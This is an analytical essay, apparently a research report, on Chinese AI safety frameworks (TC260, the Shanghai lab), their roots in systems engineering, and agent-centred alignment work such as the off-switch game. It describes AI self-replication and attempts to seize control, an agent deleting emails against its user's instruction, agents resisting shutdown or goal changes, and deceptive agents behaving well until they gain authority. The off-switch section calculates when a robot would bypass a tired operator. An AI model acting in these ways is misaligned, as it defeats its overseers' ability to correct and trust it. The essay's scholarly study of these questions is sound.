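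Sun and Wang's remedy is to regard people and AI as two subjects in balance. AI would have a body and senses, so that it could learn values from experience as people do. It would also have a limited life. Its makers could build in a gradual decline in its performance or authority, and cap its size, computing power and influence. These limits might be useful, but they fit badly with the idea of balance, because few people would feel equal to someone who had designed them to wear out. Sun and Wang partly anticipate this objection by saying that the equality exists only at the level of ideas.

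*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence, rejects three common assumptions: that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems to superintelligence, that it can be sorted into levels, and that it is a tool. The report argues that superintelligence will change the structure in which people live, and calls the danger "spherical risk".

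The term comes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as always living in shared spaces. A mother and child or two lovers form a bubble, a nation or a religion forms a larger sphere, and modern individuals live like the cells of a foam, connected but separate. Yang and colleagues add the space a person shares with an AI system.

The report's Chinese edition applies this to Jonathan Gavalas, an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father has sued Google. The report says a bubble had formed in which Gavalas had real feelings and Gemini could take no responsibility, and it treats his death as more than a technical fault or a psychological problem. This is the most convincing part of the report, because the danger grew over weeks of conversation and a tester who checked single answers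 could easily have missed it. But testers could also examine conversations that last for weeks, so the risk may be easier to identify and measure than Yang and colleagues suggest.

They propose an ethical contract between people and AI. A monitoring system would look for ethical friction, suspend any conflict it found and hand it to people to settle. It would use a four-valued logic so that two conflicting rules don't stop the whole system. In its usual form, this logic lets a statement be true, false, both or neither. An "Ethicist AI" would put this into practice, as a counterpart to the "Scientist AI" of the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

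A contract needs two parties who can keep it, but the report says that AI is not a subject in the legal or ethical sense. The report responds that the new kind of contract manages a relationship instead of exchanging rights for duties. In that case it is closer to a safety regulation, and calling it a contract adds little.

### What the Shanghai laboratory builds

The Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the best-known technical safety research in China. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent more than ten years at IBM in the United States. Under his "45° law", safety and capability should advance together, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The law is a good slogan but hard to use as a measure, because safety and capability have no common unit. A laboratory could give almost any rising line the right angle by stretching one axis.

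The laboratory's plan for safe AGI, the Causal Ladder, is modeled on the American computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ranking of causal reasoning. On the lowest rung, developers train a model to behave roughly as they wish. On the middle rung, they can inspect and intervene in it. On the top rung, the model reflects on its own actions and on its understanding of human values. Logogram compares the top rung with the American company Anthropic's method of giving a model a written constitution, and with Stuart Russell's idea that an AI should stay uncertain about what people want.

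All three rungs concern the model. So does the work on SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou presents as part of a move from making AI safe to making safe AI. Its developers trained it on worked examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check. According to Logogram, this method is not obviously different from how other companies train their leading models.

The exception is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory published in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Its users identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate the risks against those thresholds, reduce the risks and keep the process under review. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable danger.

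To analyse a risk, the laboratory's researchers consider the environment in which people will use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. These closely resemble the categories of environment, people and machine. But security specialists everywhere ask who might attack, with what and where, and the framework's steps follow the usual pattern of international risk-management standards. When the researchers applied the framework in July 2025, however, they mostly tested the models themselves for dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as helping with cyberattacks, deceiving people or copying themselves.

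The Fudan report objects that frameworks of this kind work for ordinary AI but fail for general or superintelligent systems. Part of its evidence is that the European Union didn't finish its technical standards for high-risk AI on time. This is weak evidence, because committees are often late with standards for much simpler things.

Counts of papers don't yet show how typical Shanghai is. Wu and colleagues searched the Web of Science and CNKI, the largest database of Chinese-language research, for work on AI and *anquan*, and found a steep rise in recent years. They didn't divide the papers by subject, and their results may mix research on making AI safe with research that uses AI to prevent fires or catch burglars. A better count would have people read the abstracts and separate work on a model's goals from work on its operators and surroundings. Judging by the projects themselves, laboratory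 research in Shanghai looks much more like alignment research elsewhere than like the 1981 discipline.

### Whom the authors read

The table puts the test of people and the test of texts side by side, which makes them easier to apply. It also includes Chen (2026), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in the AI era"), because the article has a section under the heading of systems theory.

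| Text | Authors' field | Where many of the ideas come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Safety engineering | Their own earlier work |
| Weng | Law and national security | Anthony Giddens on modernity, Bostrom, Dario Amodei |
| Wang Yanyu | History of science | Norbert Wiener, Bostrom, the Chinese scholar Liu Yidong |
| Liu and colleagues | Computer science | Bostrom, Moravec |
| Sun and Wang | Ethics | Wiener, Hegel, Bruno Latour |
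| Yang and colleagues | Mainly philosophy | Sloterdijk, Thomas Hobbes, Goethe |
| Chen | Political science | Max Weber, Yuval Noah Harari |

None of these authors is known to have trained in the 1981 discipline or under Qian's colleagues. Wu and colleagues, Weng, and Sun and Wang do not list Qian or Long in their references. In their methods, these authors all classify dangers, argue about concepts and propose rules, but they do not use the 1981 discipline's weighted sum or Qian's loop of revision.

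The vocabulary of systems theory can mean little, as in Chen's article. In the section on systems theory, Chen argues that a society should adopt the technology that suits its stage of development, not the most advanced one. The main support is an economist's explanation of why farmers in North America bought machines earlier than farmers in East Asia, where labour was cheap. The argument is sensible, but it would be the same in a section on economics.

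Qian's influence on Wu and colleagues is harder to judge. They name complex system science as a foundation of one of their disciplines, and they describe AI systems as constantly exchanging inputs and outputs with the outside world, much as Qian described open systems. But at least 15 of their 44 references are to their own team's work, so the citations trace their ideas back to Changsha and no further. They may still have absorbed Qian's ideas from the general culture of Chinese engineering.

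Some ideas in these texts come from China rather than abroad. Wang Yanyu draws on Liu Yidong, who has written since 1999 about "ruin-causing knowledge", meaning knowledge that makes mass destruction possible. Liu warns that AI could produce such knowledge well before it surpasses human intelligence. On this view, the danger lies in what people can learn from AI rather than in its goals or surroundings. The idea has no obvious source in systems engineering.

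Sun and Wang are closest to Qian's starting point, because they describe value alignment as a form of cybernetic control. They quote Wiener's 1960 warning that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. Qian also began from Wiener, but Sun and Wang cite Wiener directly, and they think the cybernetic hope of control is part of the problem.

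## Systems language in Chinese AI policy

Chinese officials use systems vocabulary even more freely than the academics do. Their documents seldom have references, and committees write most of them, so the tests of texts and people are hard to apply and the test of methods is the main one left.

### A phrase, a doctrine and a method

In an October 2014 decision, the Communist Party's Central Committee described advancing the rule of law as "a systems engineering project" (系统工程). The decision deals with legislation, courts, police and legal training, not technology. As usual, the phrase means only that the job is large, and removing it would not change any of the decision's measures. English translators often choose "systematic project", which omits the reference to engineering but is closer to what the officials mean.

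The "systems concept" (系统观念) is Party doctrine, and the Party expects officials to act on it. In October 2020 the Central Committee made it one of the principles for the next five-year plan. Two years later Xi Jinping told the Party congress that all things are connected and interdependent, so officials should look at them as a whole and as they change. Following this advice would mean, for example, checking the gas supply before banning coal stoves. In the winter of 2017, officials in parts of northern China banned the stoves before gas heating was ready, and some homes and schools went cold.

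But the doctrine could have come from Marxism rather than Qian. Friedrich Engels called dialectics the science of universal interconnection, and Party officials study Marxism throughout their careers. Qian studied it too and often wrote about systems in Marxist terms, so the two influences are hard to separate.

Xi set out a related idea, the "holistic view of national security" (总体国家安全观), in April 2014. It covered eleven fields, from military to ecological security, with political security as the most basic. The word for "holistic", 总体, also appears in the Chinese name of the "overall design department" that coordinated work on Qian's missiles, but it is an everyday word for "overall", so this is weak evidence of a link to systems engineering. The concept matters for AI because it allows almost any technology to be treated as a security issue. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for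 a system to supervise AI *anquan* in the national security part of its decision on economic and social reform.

Systems engineering as a method looks quite different from the systems language in AI policy. A Chinese national standard from 2021, GB/T 22032, divides the life of a system into 30 processes. Engineers who follow it find out what users need, use data and models to compare possible designs, measure progress, and verify and validate the result. Each step leaves a record that others can inspect. The standard is a Chinese edition of an international one, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, so even this method isn't specifically Qian's.

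Policy advice on AI uses the vocabulary of systems engineering but does not commit anyone to its method of building a model of the system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, proposed a four-step scheme in its *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI risk governance report", 2024): systemic governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response. The last three are standard steps in risk management. In its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance", 2026), the academy wrote that industry urgently needs a comprehensive, systematic framework for action. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* describes AI as a source of "multi-level systemic governance challenges".

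### The 2017 plan and the 2021 ethics norms

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 is mainly about making China a leader in AI by 2030. It predicts that AI will disrupt employment, privacy, law and international relations, and calls for keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable". It doesn't describe how anyone might lose control of AI.

The planners asked for a protection system that combines people, technology, materials and management, which sounds like the 1981 discipline. The list also resembles the safety inspector's checklist, but it omits the environment. It more likely comes from ordinary security work, in which Chinese managers commonly speak of protection by guards, physical barriers and technical devices. It also appears next to a request to study AI's effects on national security and state secrets.

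The tradition is easier to recognise in the plan's research agenda. The plan calls for work on hybrid-augmented intelligence with a person in the loop, and on how groups of people and machines could understand real-world situations together. It treats combining people and machines as a way to improve AI, and does not mention the combination as a possible cause of accidents. Its approach to safety is more conventional, calling for tests and indicators for an AI product's complexity, risk, uncertainty and explainability.

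A committee of experts under the science ministry published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University with an American doctorate in engineering and public policy, chaired the committee. Its members included Zeng Yi, who later proposed super co-alignment. The document sets out 18 norms for the people who manage, develop, supply and use AI, including improving data quality, avoiding bias and preparing for emergencies.

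The committee was much clearer than the 2017 planners about control. Under the norms, people should have the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time. The right to stop a system is of little use without a working off switch, which the norms leave to engineers.

### Twenty-six risks in a table

The main Chinese document on AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework lists 26 risks, of which 13 are inherent in the technology and 13 come from its use.

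TC260 divides the inherent risks into three groups. The first, from models and algorithms, includes models that nobody can explain, bias, lack of robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, and inputs that attackers design to mislead the model. The second, from data, includes illegal collection, harmful or poisoned content, careless labelling and leaks. The third covers the rest of the AI system, including back doors, attacks on computing infrastructure and interruptions to the supply of chips and software. TC260 blames the interruptions on "certain countries" that restrict exports.

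The risks in use fall into four groups:

- **Cyberspace:** harmful content, fakes that deceive people or identity checks, employees who type secrets into a chatbot, automated cyberattacks, and flaws that pass from one model to others built on it.
- **The real world:** failures in services such as finance, energy and transport, help for criminals, and help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
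- **Cognition:** "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits them, and propaganda campaigns.
- **Ethics:** discrimination, upheaval in the social order, and AI that people can no longer control.

TC260's list includes people, machine and environment, but doesn't use them as headings. The people include poorly trained data labellers, careless employees and terrorists. The environment appears under robustness, because changing conditions can make a neural network fail, and under supply chains, where it means the political environment. This idea of environment is wider than that of the 1981 discipline, which dealt with places such as cockpits and mine shafts.

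Some of the risks also involve interactions. A flaw in one model can spread to many others, and a model's mistakes can combine with improper use to interrupt an important service. But the framework ends with a table that lists each risk separately with its countermeasures, which makes combinations easy to miss.

Suppose a city uses AI to dispatch ambulances. The model occasionally misreads an address, the dispatchers have stopped checking because it is nearly always right, and then a storm doubles the number of calls. Any one of these problems would be manageable, but together they could kill someone. TC260's table has a row for unreliable output but none for this combination. Its 26 risks make 325 possible pairs, too many for any committee to write a countermeasure for each. A systems method would help engineers find the few combinations that matter in a particular control room.

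Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks. TC260 describes an AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and attempts "to seize control from humans". The matching countermeasure is efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. An AI that had copied itself to a rented server abroad would be outside these areas. TC260 prescribes the same controls for AI's effects on the traditional social order, which include changing views of employment, fertility and education. It had evidently not worked out in detail how the controls would address either risk.

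The guidelines for users in sensitive sectors, near the end, contain the most useful advice for human-machine systems. These users should avoid relying completely on AI, be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods, and record the cases in which people reject an AI's decision. Such records could help people decide when to overrule a machine that is usually more accurate than they are, a problem that metasynthesis leaves open.

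As a hypothetical example, a hospital might record 100 cases in which doctors overruled its AI and later find that the doctors were right in only 40. Suppose that in 30 of the cases the doctor knew something that wasn't in the patient's file, and that the doctors were right in 25 of those but in only 15 of the other 70. The hospital could then tell doctors to overrule the AI when they have information it lacks and to be much more reluctant otherwise, rather than telling them to overrule it less in general. TC260 asks users to analyse the disagreements but doesn't explain how.

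### Version 2.0: society as a casualty

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. It added "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society and the natural world. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that these include falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots, and heavy use of electricity, land and water.

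The new class makes the framework look more like a human-machine-environment scheme, but most of the derivative risks are harms that AI does to its surroundings, whereas the 1981 discipline studies how the environment affects the pilot and the aircraft. A data centre that uses up a town's water, for example, harms the town without making the AI more likely to malfunction. Emotional dependence is the clearest case of influence in both directions, because a lonely user and a responsive chatbot can reinforce each other's behaviour.

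Version 2.0 also included a way to grade risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project on Chinese standards, lists three factors for grading but doesn't mention a formula for combining them: where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and expect regulators in each sector to adapt it. As it stands, two regulators could both follow the framework and give the same hospital system different grades.

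The guidelines changed too. Version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, providers and users, while version 2.0 arranges the advice by stage, from research to deployment, operation and use. Systems engineers also think in life cycles, but so do software companies everywhere, so this is only weak evidence that systems engineering influenced the guidelines.

Loss of control moved up from the end of a list to the principles. Sheehan and Singer report that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Whether these would work depends on what has gone wrong. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, finds no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a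 thing no longer behaving according to the rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to direct it. When Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, it had stopped following her wishes, but she could still stop it once she reached the computer. A one-click control is designed for that situation, but it does not help if the AI has disabled the control or moved elsewhere.

The glossary is more closely connected to Qian's ideas than the frameworks are. It defines control as the ability to assess something accurately and correct it along the way, which describes feedback control. It takes this definition from a 2024 work on command and control technology. Qian's *Engineering Cybernetics* may well have influenced that work, but the same definition could appear in a textbook from almost any country.

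### Version 3.0: agents and the physical world

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports the release of the third version on 14 September 2026. The new version keeps the basic sequence of classifying risks, finding technical responses and then adding wider governance measures. In the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the inherent risks take up about six pages, the risks in use ten and the derivative risks three. A new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes up 14 pages.

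The preface explains the change by saying that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that as it becomes more closely connected with the real world, dangers in cyberspace spread to the physical world. It also warns that models have begun to improve themselves, and that the speed and direction of progress may go beyond what people can foresee and control. This second warning is about the models themselves and would fit easily into an American paper on alignment.

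In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the spread into the physical world as a structural change. The internet used to carry people's physical activities into a virtual world, and agents can now carry effects from that world back into the physical one. This is why version 3.0 lists the risks of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots, separately. Wen's account comes closer than the earlier frameworks to the idea that danger lies in the connections between a machine and its surroundings.

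One heading in version 3.0 calls for improving the "top-level design" (顶层设计) of AI safety governance. Engineers use the term for planning the whole before the parts, as the Chinese space programme did. But the Party adopted it for economic reform in 2010, and it now mostly means that the central leadership sets the general plan before the ministries act. Version 3.0 could easily have taken the term from this political usage.

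In People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, the academic Zhu Konglin made a stronger claim about interaction, saying that AI itself is neither good nor evil and that the risk comes from how people and AI interact. Zhu was answering the first of four questions about AI from that summer's Shanghai conference. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) gives this question as how humans should coexist with machines that begin to think. The preface to version 3.0 mentions the same four questions. But version 3.0's warning about self-improvement is hard to reconcile with Zhu's answer, because a model that rewrites its own code could become dangerous with hardly any human interaction.

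### What the documents have in common

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China published at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, calls for risk assessment, tests, shared information about threats, and ways to trace AI services. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has one article on AI, which supports research and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) reports that the internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint guideline on agents in May 2026. The table omits this guideline because its main purpose is to promote agents.

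| Document | Sources of risk | Interaction between them | Loss of control | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Mainly the technology and misuse of data | Hardly any | Wants AI to be controllable | Tests and indicators |
| 2021 ethics norms | People who manage, build, supply and use AI; data and algorithms | Hardly any | People may stop a system at any time | Ethical rules |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | People, machine and environment, spread over 26 risks | A few cases, such as flaws that pass between models | Last risk on the list | Countermeasures for each risk |
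| Action Plan (July 2025) | Misuse, data and opaque models | Hardly any | Wants AI to be controllable | Risk assessment and tests |
| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | As in 1.0, with more on society and resources | More cases, such as emotional dependence | A principle, with human final decisions and circuit breakers | Life-cycle advice and five grades of risk |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | None named | None | Not mentioned | Risk monitoring and assessment |
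| Framework 3.0 (2026) | As in 2.0, with agents and robots listed separately | Spread of risk from cyberspace to the physical world | A principle, with a warning about self-improvement | Classification, countermeasures and an agent framework |

Attention to interaction grew over time, and fastest when AI began to act in the world. This is evidence against a strong influence from the tradition. If Qian's ideas had shaped the policy, interaction would probably have been prominent in 2017, when the tradition was already decades old and agents were still a research topic. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 attribute the changes to advances in AI.

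The methods in these documents also come from outside Chinese systems engineering. Listing risks, grading them and matching them with countermeasures is standard practice in cybersecurity, which is TC260's field. None of the documents prescribes metasynthesis, the seven research areas of the 1981 discipline or its weighted sum. Interest in context isn't unique to China either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that the American standards institute, NIST, also stresses the setting in which people use an AI system.

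The pattern is evidence of a steady official commitment to human control, from the right to stop a system in 2021 to the principles of 2025 and 2026. That commitment is consistent with Qian's view that people should lead and machines should assist. But almost any regulator would have reason to share it, since regulators can give orders to people but not to software.

### Qian's heirs in government

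Qian wanted the state to have a permanent overall design department like the one in the missile programme. Its experts would study a national problem as a whole, using models and data, and give the leaders a choice of plans. He called this social systems engineering.

The China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering comes closest to such a department. It belongs to the state-owned corporation that builds China's rockets, and it absorbed the institute where Yu Jingyuan, Qian's co-author on open complex giant systems, had worked on price subsidies. It advises ministries and local governments and runs a regular forum in Qian's name. If systems scientists had a part in AI safety policy, one would expect to find them at this academy.

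No systems-science or space-medicine institute appears among the known drafters. Xinhua names two bodies that worked on version 3.0, a research academy for cyberspace and a technical centre of the internet regulator. TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* ("Guide to the security of AI applications: general provisions", 2026) is a better check because it lists 22 organisations, including standards institutes, information centres of several ministries, two state banks, Huawei, Alibaba's cloud company and an AI centre in Shanghai. The closest of these to a systems-science or space-medicine institute is an industry ministry institute that tests the reliability of electronic products, including how they withstand heat and vibration.

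The check is limited because the list ends with "and others", and any of the 51 people named as drafters may have studied systems engineering at university. Still, an institution with an important role would probably be on the list. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds a more general reason for doubt, which is that many of the lively academic debates about AI governance in China seem to have little influence on policy. If so, even a systems scientist with good ideas about AI might have trouble getting them into a framework.

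### Wu Hequan on keeping control of agents

Wu Hequan, a telecommunications engineer and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made one of the clearest Chinese arguments for human control of AI agents in an interview that China Daily excerpted in March 2026. Wu is enthusiastic about agents and calls them partners for people, not just tools, because they learn from practice and can use databases and other software.

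The same abilities worry him. An agent that learns from experience can learn things that are false, because it has no good way to check them. Several agents working together may make conflicting decisions or compete for resources. An agent may exceed its authority, and it will then be hard to decide who is liable, since the cause could be the model's training, the tools, the agent's memory or an unclear instruction from its user. If criminals hack an agent, they gain access to everything it can use.

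Wu's list of possible causes shows how an accident can come from several parts of a system at once. He proposes practical remedies. Agents should have limited permissions, with strict limits on anything that involves money or privacy, and common rules for working with one another. Operators should record everything an agent does, including changes to its memory. Users can ask an agent to propose a plan and wait for a decision before carrying it out.

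The last measure works only if something enforces it, since Yue's agent ignored a similar instruction. Wu's limits on permissions are a stronger protection, because an agent without permission to delete would have had to ask. Someone who has to approve 200 plans a day will also soon stop reading them, which is another reason to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

Wu also wants people to extend an agent's authority gradually, beginning with simple, low-risk tasks. But a good record on those tasks can be less reassuring than it looks. If an agent completes 300 of them without a mistake, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 1%, since an agent that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A failure rate just below 1% is fine for looking up train times, but not for making thousands of payments. The agent may also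 fail more often on harder tasks, and a deceptive agent would have a reason to behave well until it had more authority.

Wu's conclusion that people should always keep control is stronger than his opening remark that language models lack real understanding. Even an agent that understood the world very well could exceed its authority, be compromised by an attacker or leave nobody clearly liable. His argument therefore holds up better than Liu Wei's as AI improves. Its debt to Qian is doubtful, though, because limited permissions and activity logs are long-established computer security tools that a telecommunications engineer would know well.

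### Whose control?

Critics of the Chinese state can object that holistic language is useful for political control. If everything in society is connected, almost anything may affect society's safety, so officials have a reason to supervise everything. Samantha Hoffman made a version of this argument before the current frameworks existed, in her 2017 doctoral thesis, *Programming China*. She linked the Party's methods of managing society to systems engineering and argued that these methods serve to keep the Party in power.

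The frameworks give the objection plenty of support. TC260's first version lists threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI content. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. They also observe that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too, so a call for human control can express fear of losing either. Foreign policy is also a factor. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesperson, asked about American plans for the unrestricted military use of AI, called for human control of all AI-enabled weapon systems.

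Dong (2025), writing from Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that everyone who defines AI risk gains something from the definition. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and necessary partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics extends Europe's expertise in regulation, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong adds that a risk can be real even when it is used politically, and that everyone still needs technical research and emergency plans.

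This is fair, but it doesn't show that all the definitions are equally harmless. Exaggerating one kind of risk may win a company a contract, but it can let a state silence people. The better reply is that the objection applies only to some measures. An emergency stop for a power grid would be worth having even if China had no censorship, whereas a filter that blocks criticism of the Party has no safety purpose once censorship is set aside. Censorship also doesn't depend on systems theory, since governments suppressed newspapers long before cybernetics existed.

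Some measures serve both purposes, which makes them difficult to assess. TC260 wants digital certificates for public AI services and labels for tracing the source of AI-generated content. Investigators could use the same records to find someone who defrauded a pensioner with a cloned voice or someone who made a satirical video about an official. Whether the records protect people depends mostly on who may search them and whether a court can refuse a search.

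## Agent-centred alignment, and both framings tried on the same cases

TC260's frameworks list loss of control alongside leaked data and falling demand for labour. Alignment researchers who use the agent-centred framing treat loss of control as the main danger and look for its cause in the AI system itself. In their account, the system chooses the actions it expects to score highest on an objective that differs from the one its designers wanted. This difference does more harm the more capable the system is.

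A machine that gets better at its task can do more damage, although better machines usually do less. Suppose the owner of an office block tells a program to cut the electricity bill. At first it controls only the lights, and it saves £50 a day by dimming them in empty corridors. Then the owner lets it control the heating as well, and in January it turns the heating off. It now saves £500 a day, but the staff are so cold that the owner loses £2,000 worth of work a day. The program is doing ten times better at the task it was given, while the owner has gone from gaining £50 a day to losing a net £1,500.

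The program can make the staff cold without any hostility towards them. Its objective doesn't include temperature, so nothing in it stops the program at 16 degrees, or at 6. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the general problem: a system that optimises some quantities will often push those its objective leaves out to extreme values.

### Where the framing comes from

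In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone with consistent preferences can be treated as maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Early AI researchers adopted this as their idea of intelligence. People supply the objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model and points out that control theorists and operations researchers work the same way.

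Those were Qian's two subjects, so the framings have a common origin. The 1981 discipline's weighted sum of safety, efficiency and economy is also a fixed objective, and it goes wrong in the same way if someone leaves out a quantity that matters. But an aircraft designer calculates the sum before the aircraft is built and can reject an absurd answer. In the standard model, the machine maximises its objective while it runs and may act before anyone has seen the answer.

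Worry about controlling thinking machines goes back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing, in a radio talk, considered keeping them in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, since a machine that is off can't finish its task. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) put the argument into two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as counting grains of sand. The second is that agents with very different goals would still have reasons to do some of the same things. They would try to stay in operation, and they would resist changes to their goals, because an agent with new goals would stop pursuing the old ones.

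Liu Wei and Bostrom both draw on David Hume. Liu takes Hume to show that machines have no values, while Bostrom reaches the more alarming conclusion that a machine could have any goal and that greater intelligence wouldn't correct a bad one. Today's agents fit Bostrom's version better, since they pursue goals whether or not anyone would call those goals values.

Neither thesis establishes how likely the danger is, which depends on how people build the systems. The first is about which combinations are possible and doesn't predict which goals developers will produce. The second describes a tendency, and Bostrom gives exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

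A machine might be able to learn the right objective even if nobody can write it down. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell proposed inferring what people want from what they do. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that this approach assumes the machine only watches and the person acts as if alone. Both assumptions are unrealistic when a person and a robot cook a meal together. A cook who knows that the robot is learning can show it a step slowly, and the robot can offer an onion and see whether the cook takes it.

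*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a two-player game between a person and a robot. Both do well when the person gets what the person wants, but at first only the person knows what that is. The paper proves that a person who behaves like an expert working alone can do worse than one who teaches the robot. So by 2016 one of the main formal versions of the agent-centred framing already included a human partner.

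### The off-switch example

The same group then asked whether a robot would let someone switch it off. Imagine a household robot that is about to throw away a box of old papers. It wants what is best for the owner but isn't sure what that is. With probability 0.6 the box is rubbish and clearing it out is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.4 it contains something precious and the loss is worth −20. In the model of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot has three choices:

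- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Propose the action and let the owner decide:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the best choice because the owner knows what is in the box. If it is rubbish, the owner lets the robot carry on. If it isn't, the owner presses the switch and prevents the loss of 20. The robot keeps its off switch because the owner's decision whether to press it gives the robot information it lacks. A robot certain of its objective would learn nothing from that decision, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

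An earlier attempt to make a machine accept shutdown only made it indifferent to the switch. Russell later built the newer idea into three principles, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The figure of 6 depends on the generous assumption that the owner knows the action's true value and always chooses accordingly. An owner might instead choose wrongly some of the time, whatever is in the box. The table shows how much of this error the arrangement can tolerate as the robot grows more confident that the action is good.

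| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A very confident robot will therefore defer only to a nearly faultless person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of human error, unlike the table's, makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake, but it leads to the same conclusion. Refusing to defer is sometimes right, and they give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot may be confident and wrong, and then it will ignore the people who could correct it.

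Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also warn that if the robot has another source of information, it may disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. In a later version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance picks the value of the action and only the person learns it, which makes the assumption about the person's knowledge explicit but no more realistic.

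In the game, the owner's error rate is a given, but engineers in the 1981 discipline study what determines it. Suppose an operator misjudges 10% of a robot's plans when rested, and 25% at the end of a night shift in front of a cluttered screen. For the robot that is 90% confident, deferring is worth 7.9 with the rested operator and about 6.3 with the tired one, while acting at once is worth 7. The robot should therefore defer to the operator when he is rested and bypass him when he is tired. This means that conditions in the control room could determine whether a well-designed robot leaves its off switch enabled.

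### Point by point

| | Human-machine-environment framing | Agent-centred framing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | People, machine and surroundings together | One AI system and its objective |
| Cause of harm | A fault in one part, or a bad combination of parts | The system pursues something its designers didn't want |
| The human's role | A part of the system, who can tire and make mistakes | The source of the right objective, and the overseer |
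| Remedy | Change the equipment, the task, the working conditions or the staff's training | Change what the system learns to pursue, and keep it open to correction |
| Success | The whole works safely, efficiently and economically | The system does what people want, even when nobody is checking |

The columns simplify both sides. Russell also calls for a theory of how to fit AI systems into society, which he compares to city planning for buildings, but he mentions it only in passing before turning to the machine's objective. Chinese engineers do look for faults inside machines.

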